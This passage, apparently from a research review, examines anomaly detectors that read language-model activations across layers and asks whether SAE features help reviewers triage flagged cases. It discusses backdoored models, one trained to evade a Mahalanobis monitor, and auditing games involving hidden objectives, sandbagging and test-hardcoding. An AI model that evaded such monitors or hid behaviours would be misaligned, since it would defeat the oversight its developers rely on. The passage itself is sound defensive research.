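A single layer can score much higher than the average layer or a combination of layers. On Mistral's sentiment questions, attributions split along principal components and scored with LOF reached 0.817 at layer 25, while the average layer scored 0.531 and combining layers gave 0.552. The 0.817 overstates how well attributions would detect this anomaly in practice, because a designer without labels would have had no reason to pick layer 25.

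The best layer's advantage can also be partly luck. If 32 layers are all no better than chance, and each measured AUROC has an independent sampling error of 0.03, the best of them will score about 0.56 on average. EleutherAI's procedure reduces this effect by averaging over about ten datasets and using the same layer for all of them. Picking a different best layer for each dataset would have inflated the methods' scores more.

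Results from the quirky models give little reason to expect that the layer that best detects planted anomalies will also work best for unknown ones. For the Mahalanobis distance on activations, Johnston and colleagues list layer 25 as best on Mistral and layer 10 as best on Llama, although the models have the same number of layers and answered the same kinds of questions. Even within Llama, layer 10 scored only 0.503 on sentiment, below the average layer's 0.532.

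### When combining makes detection worse

In EleutherAI's blog report, attributions scored with the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's hemisphere questions averaged 0.759 at individual layers but 0.666 with the layers combined. This example is unreliable, because the later paper reports that combining the layers raised the score from 0.781 to 0.814.

The blog report has larger drops from combining layers among the attributions split along principal components. With the Mahalanobis distance on subtraction, the average layer scored 0.824 and layer 28 scored 0.991, but the combined score was 0.505. On multiplication, the average layer scored 0.745 and the combined score was 0.502.

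The cause may again be a difference in scale, this time between layers. Suppose scores on normal inputs have a standard deviation of 1 at one layer and 100 at another, and an anomaly raises only the first layer's score, by 5. The average of the two scores rises by 2.5, but its standard deviation is about 50, so the AUROC is 0.51. If we first divide each score by its standard deviation, the AUROC is 0.99.

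Rescaling won't help if most layers give misleading scores. On Llama's sentiment questions, attributions with the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.809 at layer 31, but they averaged 0.441 across individual layers and scored 0.322 with all layers combined. Even with equal weights, the other layers would together outweigh layer 31.

Joining the layers' attributions into one vector did worse on average than scoring each layer separately and combining the scores. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, joining gave a mean AUROC of 0.755, against 0.805 for combining scores. Much of that gap comes from modular addition, where Mistral had barely learned the planted behaviour. Without that task, the means are 0.785 and 0.804. Joining did much better on the hemisphere questions, at 0.850 against 0.666, possibly because the anomaly there involved an unusual combination of effects in different layers.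 For probe shift, the two approaches were nearly equal, at 0.837 and 0.848.

### Why probe shift depends less on the layer

EleutherAI found that probe shift was particularly insensitive to the choice of layer. With the Mahalanobis distance, single layers scored an average of 0.784 with probe shift and 0.739 with activations, over the nine datasets that have scores for both. A designer who picked a layer at random would therefore have done somewhat better on average with probe shift on Mistral.

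One likely reason is that probe shift already draws on several layers. For a probe at layer 20, probe shift includes the effects of interventions at every earlier layer, so moving the probe by a few layers changes only part of the representation.

A less favourable explanation is that the method was detecting the names. In EleutherAI's plots for the population questions, a structure visible in the attributions at layer 4 also appeared in the probe-shift effects at every layer. This could happen if early interventions remove the "Bob" label, as EleutherAI suspected. Probe shift would then be stable on these questions because the name affects every probe, and it might be less stable for an anomaly without such an early cue.

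### Scoring the pattern of layer scores

A designer can treat the layers' scores as a vector and run a second anomaly detector on it instead of averaging them. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) tests this on text classifiers that receive unfamiliar kinds of text. The method scores each layer with a standard measure, such as the Mahalanobis distance, then fits the second detector to the layer scores of normal training texts, so it needs no anomalous examples.

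The second detector can be, for example, LOF or an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats points that take few splits to isolate as outliers. Either can learn that a score of 500 is normal at one layer but anomalous at another. Both can also detect unusual combinations of scores, such as a high score at layer 5 and a low one at layer 6 when the two normally rise together.

The experiments covered four models and over 186 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, in English, French, Spanish and German. The last layer, which most earlier text detectors used, was rarely the best, and the best layer varied with the kind of unfamiliar text. The combined detectors did about as well as the best layer chosen using labels, a better result than combining layers achieved on Llama.

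However, unfamiliar text is easier to detect than an unfamiliar mechanism, and the method used the classifiers' labelled classes to compare each text with every class separately. Two earlier studies of image models, also cited in the paper, found no significant improvement from combining layers. Karmacharya and colleagues did find one in more recent image experiments, so the benefit seems to depend on the model and the scoring rule.

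Adapting this method to raw activations in a language model would require holding out some trusted examples from the first detector to fit the second. Suppose we estimate a 4,096-dimensional covariance matrix from 5,000 Gaussian examples. Those examples will have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of about 4,100, but new normal inputs will average about 22,700, because the estimated matrix fits the original examples too closely. A second detector fitted to the scores of the original 5,000 would then flag nearly every new input.

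### Following an input's neighbours

TED, short for topological evolution dynamics, is a backdoor detector that follows an input's path through the layers. At each layer, it ranks a set of normal examples by their distance from the new input and records the rank of the nearest one that belongs to the class the model predicted. *TED-LaST* (2025) writes the resulting vector as

$$\text{TED}(x) = [K_1(x), K_2(x), \dots, K_N(x)]$$

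where $K_l(x)$ is the rank at layer $l$. An outlier detector fitted to the vectors of normal inputs then scores new ones.

Suppose a normal picture of an aeroplane has ranks 8, 3, 1 and 1 at four layers, because other aeroplanes are among its nearest neighbours almost from the start. A picture of a cat with a trigger that makes the classifier answer "aeroplane" might have ranks 60, 55, 40 and 1, because it stays among the cats until the trigger takes effect. A detector that scored only the last layer, where both pictures have rank 1, could miss the triggered picture, but its ranks across all four layers are clearly unusual.

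Ranks can be compared across layers with different scales, since a rank of 3 means the same thing at every layer. The vector also has only one number per layer. But a rank doesn't measure absolute distance, so an activation far from all normal examples can still have a rank of 1 if the nearest one belongs to the predicted class. *TED++* (2025) modifies the method by fitting a tube around the normal activations at each layer and ranking new activations relative to its boundary. It is meant to work even with very few normal examples.

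Keenan and colleagues included TED in their tests on backdoored language models. Both detectors in the table read eight layers, so the table compares two ways of using several layers.

| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis | TED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.770 |
| Gemma, simple | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| Gemma, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| Llama, simple | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.682 |
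| Llama, simple | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.731 |
| Llama, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.830 |
| Gemma, contextual | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 |
| Gemma, trained to hide | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.910 |

TED detected the contextual trigger better than the Mahalanobis distance did, but it would still be a weak detector in practice. With an AUROC of 0.761, it would catch about 26% of triggered inputs at a threshold that flags 5% of normal ones, assuming the scores for both groups are Gaussian with equal spread. Under the same assumption, the Mahalanobis distance would catch about 7%.

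The model trained to hide its backdoor gives TED an unfair advantage, because its training penalised high scores from a Mahalanobis detector that read the same eight layers. TED's 0.910 shows that the model could mostly evade one scoring rule and still leave a detectable path, but an attacker who expected TED could have penalised that path too. *TED-LaST* is an attempt to strengthen TED against attackers who adapt to it.

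On Llama, TED was far behind at every stage of training, even though it had detected the same trigger well on Gemma. Both models write free text, so they have no fixed set of predicted classes. That may be a difficulty for TED, which was designed for classifiers, but it doesn't explain why the results differ between the two models.

### Dictionaries that span layers

Sparse autoencoders usually describe one layer at a time. With 32 layers and 32,768 features each, a designer would have over a million features to score, many of them describing the same concept as it persists through the residual stream. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several layers. It reads the activations $x_l$ at every layer $l$ and computes each feature as

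$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l w_{i,l} \cdot x_l + b_i\Big)$$

It then uses the same features to rebuild the activations at all those layers. A concept that persists through 20 layers can therefore be one feature instead of 20, so a count of newly active features would include it only once. Training also determines how to weight the layers, so the designer doesn't have to.

The weights a crosscoder uses to combine layers are trained for reconstruction and may not suit anomaly detection. Suppose a feature normally receives a contribution of 1 from each of ten layers, for a total of 10. If a new input contributes 2 at each of the first five layers and nothing at the last five, the total is still 10 and the feature looks normal. A separate autoencoder at layer 8 could show that the concept had disappeared. With a crosscoder, the detector would have to look for the change in each layer's reconstruction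 error, and it would again need a way to combine layers.

A cross-layer transcoder keeps more information about layer position. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The detector can identify the layer where a feature became active, but it still needs attributions to identify which of the feature's later contributions affected the output.

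The quirky-model experiments don't settle whether either design would help. Combining EleutherAI's two Llama autoencoders raised the mean AUROC for the count of newly active features only from 0.736 to 0.737. Both autoencoders cover late layers, so a shared dictionary for those layers would probably have made little difference. A more useful test would also cover early and middle layers, on a model such as the quirky Mistral, where the signal varies from layer to layer.

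## Do interpretable features help people judge a flagged case?

Whatever a detector scores, a person still has to triage the cases it flags, which means deciding whether each one is harmless, needs more study or calls for action. No published controlled trial appears to have tested whether people triage anomalies better with SAE features than without them, although the short English descriptions that usually come with the features seem well suited to the task. In the closest experiments, language models did the investigating, and SAE features gave them little or no help.

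### What a reviewer needs to know

A reviewer has to find out what was unusual about the model's processing, whether it affected the output, and whether it matters. A harmless new topic can cause a flag, as can a harmless new mechanism, such as the clever defence in Christiano's vault example. Deciding whether the anomaly matters usually takes knowledge from outside the model, such as what its owners want it to do.

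Suppose a company uses a language model to approve or reject invoices, and its trusted set is 2,000 invoices that staff have checked. The model is supposed to approve an invoice if the total matches the purchase order. It approves an invoice from a new Portuguese supplier, and the detector flags it. The total matches, but the model approved the invoice because of a note claiming that the finance director had already authorised payment. The decision was right this time, but the model would also have approved a fraudulent invoice with the same note.

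What the reviewer learns depends on the detector:

- **A distance.** The reviewer sees that the invoice's activations are further from the trusted mean than those of any trusted invoice. This is a reason to look at the invoice, but it gives no hint about what to look for. The reviewer might notice the Portuguese text and dismiss the flag as a false alarm.
- **Newly active SAE features.** The labels are "Portuguese business letters", "cities in Portugal" and "appeals to a superior's authority". The last one gives the reviewer something to check, but nothing in the list shows which of these features affected the decision.
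- **Attention heads with unusual effects.** Head 5 in layer 17 raised the logit for "approve" by 2.1 relative to "reject", although its effect on trusted invoices is always close to zero. A head that normally adds 1.8 added almost nothing. The reviewer now knows that the decision depended on something different, but has to check which tokens head 5 attended to before the note comes to light.
- **Trusted invoices that explain the decision least.** These are the ones whose losses moved least with the flagged invoice's loss when the detector perturbed the model's parameters. If the mechanism is new, almost every trusted invoice qualifies, so the list is nearly useless. The few with the highest correlations would be more informative. If a manager had waived the usual check on all of them, the reviewer might start to suspect the note.

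At best, each of these suggests a hypothesis, which the reviewer can test by editing the invoice and running the model again. The reviewer has to keep the note and change the total so that it no longer matches. If the model still approves the invoice, there is a serious problem. Deleting the note instead wouldn't reveal anything, because the total matches and the model would approve the invoice anyway. An explanation is useful if it leads the reviewer to the right edit sooner than reading the invoice would.

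### Explaining a distance with SAE features

The detector and the explanation can use different representations. Erik Jenner's list of research projects includes an idea from Jordan Taylor, who noticed that many detectors can identify what made the activations unusual, such as a large component in one direction. Researchers could then interpret that component to decide whether the anomaly was bad.

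For the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, we can calculate how much each SAE feature contributed. In the earlier notation, with feature strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, we have $x = c + \sum_i f_i d_i + e$, where $e$ is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Let $m_i$ and $\bar e$ be the averages of $f_i$ and $e$ on trusted data, and let $u = \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)$. Then

$$d(x)^2 = (x-\mu)^\top u = \sum_i (f_i - m_i)\, d_i^\top u + (e - \bar e)^\top u$$

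Each term in the sum except the last is one feature's share of the squared distance, and the last is the share the SAE leaves unexplained. A feature weaker than usual also gets a share, although it would not appear in a list of newly active features.

In the earlier example with two coordinates and a correlation of 0.9, the point $(1, -1)$ had a squared distance of 20. Suppose features A and B stand for the first and second coordinates. At this point, A is 1 above its average, B is 1 below, and $u = (10, -10)$, so each contributes 10 to the squared distance. At $(1, 1)$, A is just as strong but contributes only 0.53. A's contribution depends heavily on B's value, so a reviewer who sees only "feature A: 10" could easily miss that the unusual part was the combination of A and B.

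The unexplained share may also be large. An SAE is trained to reduce ordinary squared error, which does little to make it capture directions in which activations hardly vary, but the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions the most weight. If the SAE misses a departure of 0.1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, its squared error rises by only 0.01, but the departure adds 100 to the squared distance. When most of the distance is in the error term, the listed features explain little of the flag, and the reviewer should know that.

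Even an accurate breakdown describes only the model's state. In the invoice case, the Portuguese features might account for most of the distance and the appeal-to-authority feature for very little, even though only the authority feature affected the decision.

### Too many features to read

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes two practical problems with using SAEs to study transcripts. An SAE works on one token position at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of the features also represent things irrelevant to safety, such as syntax or how the model words a decision. Anthropic's researchers tried workarounds, including contrasting prompts to isolate relevant features, but still found the process unwieldy.

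Their update proposes turn-averaged SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct the average of the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn. A turn is one message from the user or the assistant. With 128 active features per vector, a 500-token response has about 64,000 feature activations in an ordinary SAE and about 128 in a turn-averaged one. Averaging should smooth away details of individual tokens and preserve properties of the whole response, such as its topic or tone.

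*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) compares an ordinary SAE with a turn-averaged one on Qwen 2.5 7B. In one example, the model was asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and incorrectly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged SAE had a feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, which would be much more useful to a reviewer. However, the researchers chose their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast.

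Larger tests on 2,000 turns used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Given only the labels of a turn's features, the judge had to pick that turn out of ten. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary features ranked by their highest activation on any token. In another test, the judge was given a summary of the turn and chose which of two feature lists described the turn more completely. It chose the turn-averaged features over the same ordinary ones in 79.7% of comparisons, or 77% according to the June update.

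A reviewer could use both kinds of list. The detector flagged the case because it differs from trusted ones, and the features that best distinguish one text from others seem more likely to show how it differs. Turn-averaged features would then help the reviewer understand the response as a whole, though an anomaly confined to one token could disappear in the average. Der and colleagues didn't test triage, and describing an ordinary chat message is a different task from working out what went wrong in an unusual one.

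### Ranking features by activity or by effect

If a reviewer can look at only 20 features, the simplest way to choose them is to take the most active ones, or those whose activity differs most from normal. However, an active feature may not have affected the output.

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI ranked SAE features, which researchers there call "latents", by their estimated effect. They sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with an unwanted behaviour and one without.

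For each response, they applied the mean-ablation form of attribution patching to each feature's direction at each prompt token, using the gradient of the loss on the response. This estimates how much less likely the response would become if the activations' component along that direction were set to its average. For example, a component 3 above average with a gradient of −0.2 has an estimated effect of 0.6. A component 10 above average with a gradient of zero has an estimated effect of zero, although it would be at the top of a list ranked by activity.

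Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these estimates over the prompt's tokens, took the difference between the two responses in each pair, and kept the 100 features with the largest average differences. For comparison, they picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one.

One study used 35 pairs of responses from a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and the other used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. Both checked the rankings by strengthening or suppressing each feature and having a language model grade the new responses (GPT-5 in the health study). In both studies, more of the features ranked by effect changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

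The two rankings differ in more than whether they use activity or effect, since one compares responses from a single model and the other compares two models. The paired responses follow the same prompt, so activations on the prompt are identical and couldn't have distinguished them. Ranking features by their activity during the responses would have been a closer comparison. Still, estimating effects very likely helps to find features that have them.

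This method suits visible misbehaviour better than the invoice case. If the model approves the invoice every time, the reviewer has no rejection to pair with an approval. The reviewer would instead have to compare each feature's effect with its usual effect on trusted invoices, as attribution-based detectors do for attention heads.

Effects can also reveal when something important is missing. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activity fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several were related to being a helpful assistant, and the researchers found these were causally linked to good behaviour. A list of newly active features would have omitted them. In the invoice case, the most informative sign might be that a feature for comparing totals had stopped affecting the decision.

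Der and colleagues used turn-averaged features to build an attribution graph for a 14-turn conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense. An automatic procedure reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300, and the researchers traced the important connections by hand. These led from the nonsense back to a feature for attempts to override the model's safety rules, and from there to features for earlier topics in the conversation. With ordinary SAE features, the same process led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which did not explain the nonsense. This is only one conversation, and getting from 1,300 nodes to a readable explanation still required a researcher's work.

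### Can a reviewer trust the labels?

Researchers usually label a feature by having a language model read the texts on which the feature is most active and describe what they have in common. Even an accurate description of those texts may mislead a reviewer about what the feature does.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that the same feature had the largest estimated effect in both of their studies. GPT-5 described it as "long-form political argumentation", based on the texts that activated it most. But when the researchers strengthened the feature, the model's responses became provocative and aggressive, often with violent rhetoric. This increased misalignment by 53% in one study and undesirable validation by 40% in the other. A reviewer who saw a label about political argument on a flagged health answer could reasonably have ignored the label.

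In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also criticise labels inferred from outside observation as superficial. They insert a feature's direction into a language model's activations and fine-tune the model's later layers to describe it. Their system can describe features it wasn't trained on, and it doesn't need a collection of texts that activate them. Reviewers would still need to check whether these descriptions predict what the features do.

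Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then automatically labelled 100 sampled features from each SAE. To score a label, they showed it to a language model with passages that had some tokens marked, and asked whether the marks matched the tokens on which the feature was active.

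In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Scores were near chance only in a control where the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise. So a high score doesn't show that a feature represents anything the model has learned.

A label can be correct without showing anything about how the model reached its decision. For example, if a feature in a random network is active on the word "director", then "the word 'director'" is a correct label, but it only describes text that the reviewer can already read.

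There is also some evidence that trained models have more interesting features than these scores reflect. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to be active on only one or a few different tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. They cite a study of chess transcripts in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones, and another in which label scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models. They suggest that language may differ from chess because useful concepts in language tend to be rare, which suits SAEs even when the model is untrained. In their own experiments, the gap in scores between trained and random models was smaller for larger models.

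So a reviewer can't rely on an SAE's average label score, but might still learn something from a particular feature after checking it. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents an interface for checking features in text classifiers. Users can see examples that activate a feature, enter their own text to see whether it also activates the feature, and compare the feature's strength with the classifier's predictions and errors. In the invoice case, a reviewer could check whether the "appeals to authority" feature also responds to an ordinary signature from the finance director.

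*DECODE* (2026) describes another system that brings people back into labelling. The system treats agreement between several automatic explainers as a sign that a label is reliable. Comparing explainers can help find labels that depend on one explainer's quirks. But if all the explainers are given the same texts, they could all label a feature as political argument and miss its effect on the model's behaviour.

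### Tests with human and model investigators

Some of the evidence comes from auditing games, in which investigators look for a behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found that a model had a hidden objective related to exploiting its reward, but this result doesn't show how much SAE features contributed. In the game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people found evidence from model internals hard to interpret and trust, and the researchers tried SAEs only after the answers were known.

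In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with a language model as the investigator. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to identify the behaviour in each version. It had 16 attempts at each version with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right.

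The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best extra tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue. SAE features helped little on any type of model tested.

SAE features did help in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. With one of these models, the investigator discovered the scepticism in one of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in eight of 16 when it also had SAE features. Feature labels about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But three other tools helped more, with 14 or 15 successes each.

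Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to tests. Its SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easier to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis than to come up with the right hypothesis.

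Triage should be easier than this in one respect, because the reviewer of a flagged case has the input that caused the flag. The SAE tool showed features from 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered the hidden behaviour. A more capable investigator might also have made better use of the clues.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) came closer to triage in *Would this change your answer?* by testing explanations of individual cases. They used a language model to find unexpected behaviour in models' responses, mostly to real user prompts, then edited the prompts to see what changed the behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that picks a random number. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the code's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

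The researchers then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it made it at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15 points. The right answers came from these measurements rather than a judge's opinion. Predicting the effect of an edit is much like the reviewer's task of working out which edit to the invoice would reveal the problem.

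As a baseline, Opus saw only the transcript. In the SAE condition, it could also make five requests, each giving it the labels of the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens it chose. This didn't improve its predictions for either Gemma 3 27B or the smaller Qwen3 8B. Two other tools, which describe activations in ordinary sentences, didn't help either. The researchers got similar results when they replaced Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and when they tried to improve how the models used the tools.

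The tools' outputs affected Opus's predictions, improving some and making others worse. They usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were mostly visible in the transcript already. Opus needed the causal link between them, which the outputs of one of the sentence-writing tools stated explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This is fairly strong evidence that giving an investigator a list of the most active features doesn't improve their judgements. It is weaker evidence against SAE features ranked by effect, which the researchers didn't test. Every case also began with something odd in the model's responses, so the transcript was a strong baseline. Internal evidence may help more when the output looks normal, as in the invoice case.

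In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviours, such as deceiving a grader, might have clearer internal representations than simple coding mistakes. But they don't find it encouraging that the tools failed on behaviours whose causes were simple and easy to check. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive until someone confirms them by changing the prompt or activations.

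None of these experiments measured whether explanations help people sort real anomalies from false alarms. The closest model for such a study comes from computer security. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a trial in which 167 professional analysts each judged a queue of 25 emails. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts and explanations, and another group of 59 saw the emails in the same order without them. Comparing these two groups separates the effect of the verdicts and explanations from the effect of putting suspicious emails first. The researchers also made sure the agent was wrong about some emails so they could measure whether analysts trusted it too much.

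To test whether SAE features help reviewers, researchers could give three groups the same flagged cases in the same order, including many false alarms. One group would see only the transcripts and anomaly scores, and another would also see labelled features. The third should see plausible labels taken from unrelated features. If reviewers were more confident with the real labels but no more accurate than with the unrelated ones, the labels would be harmful.
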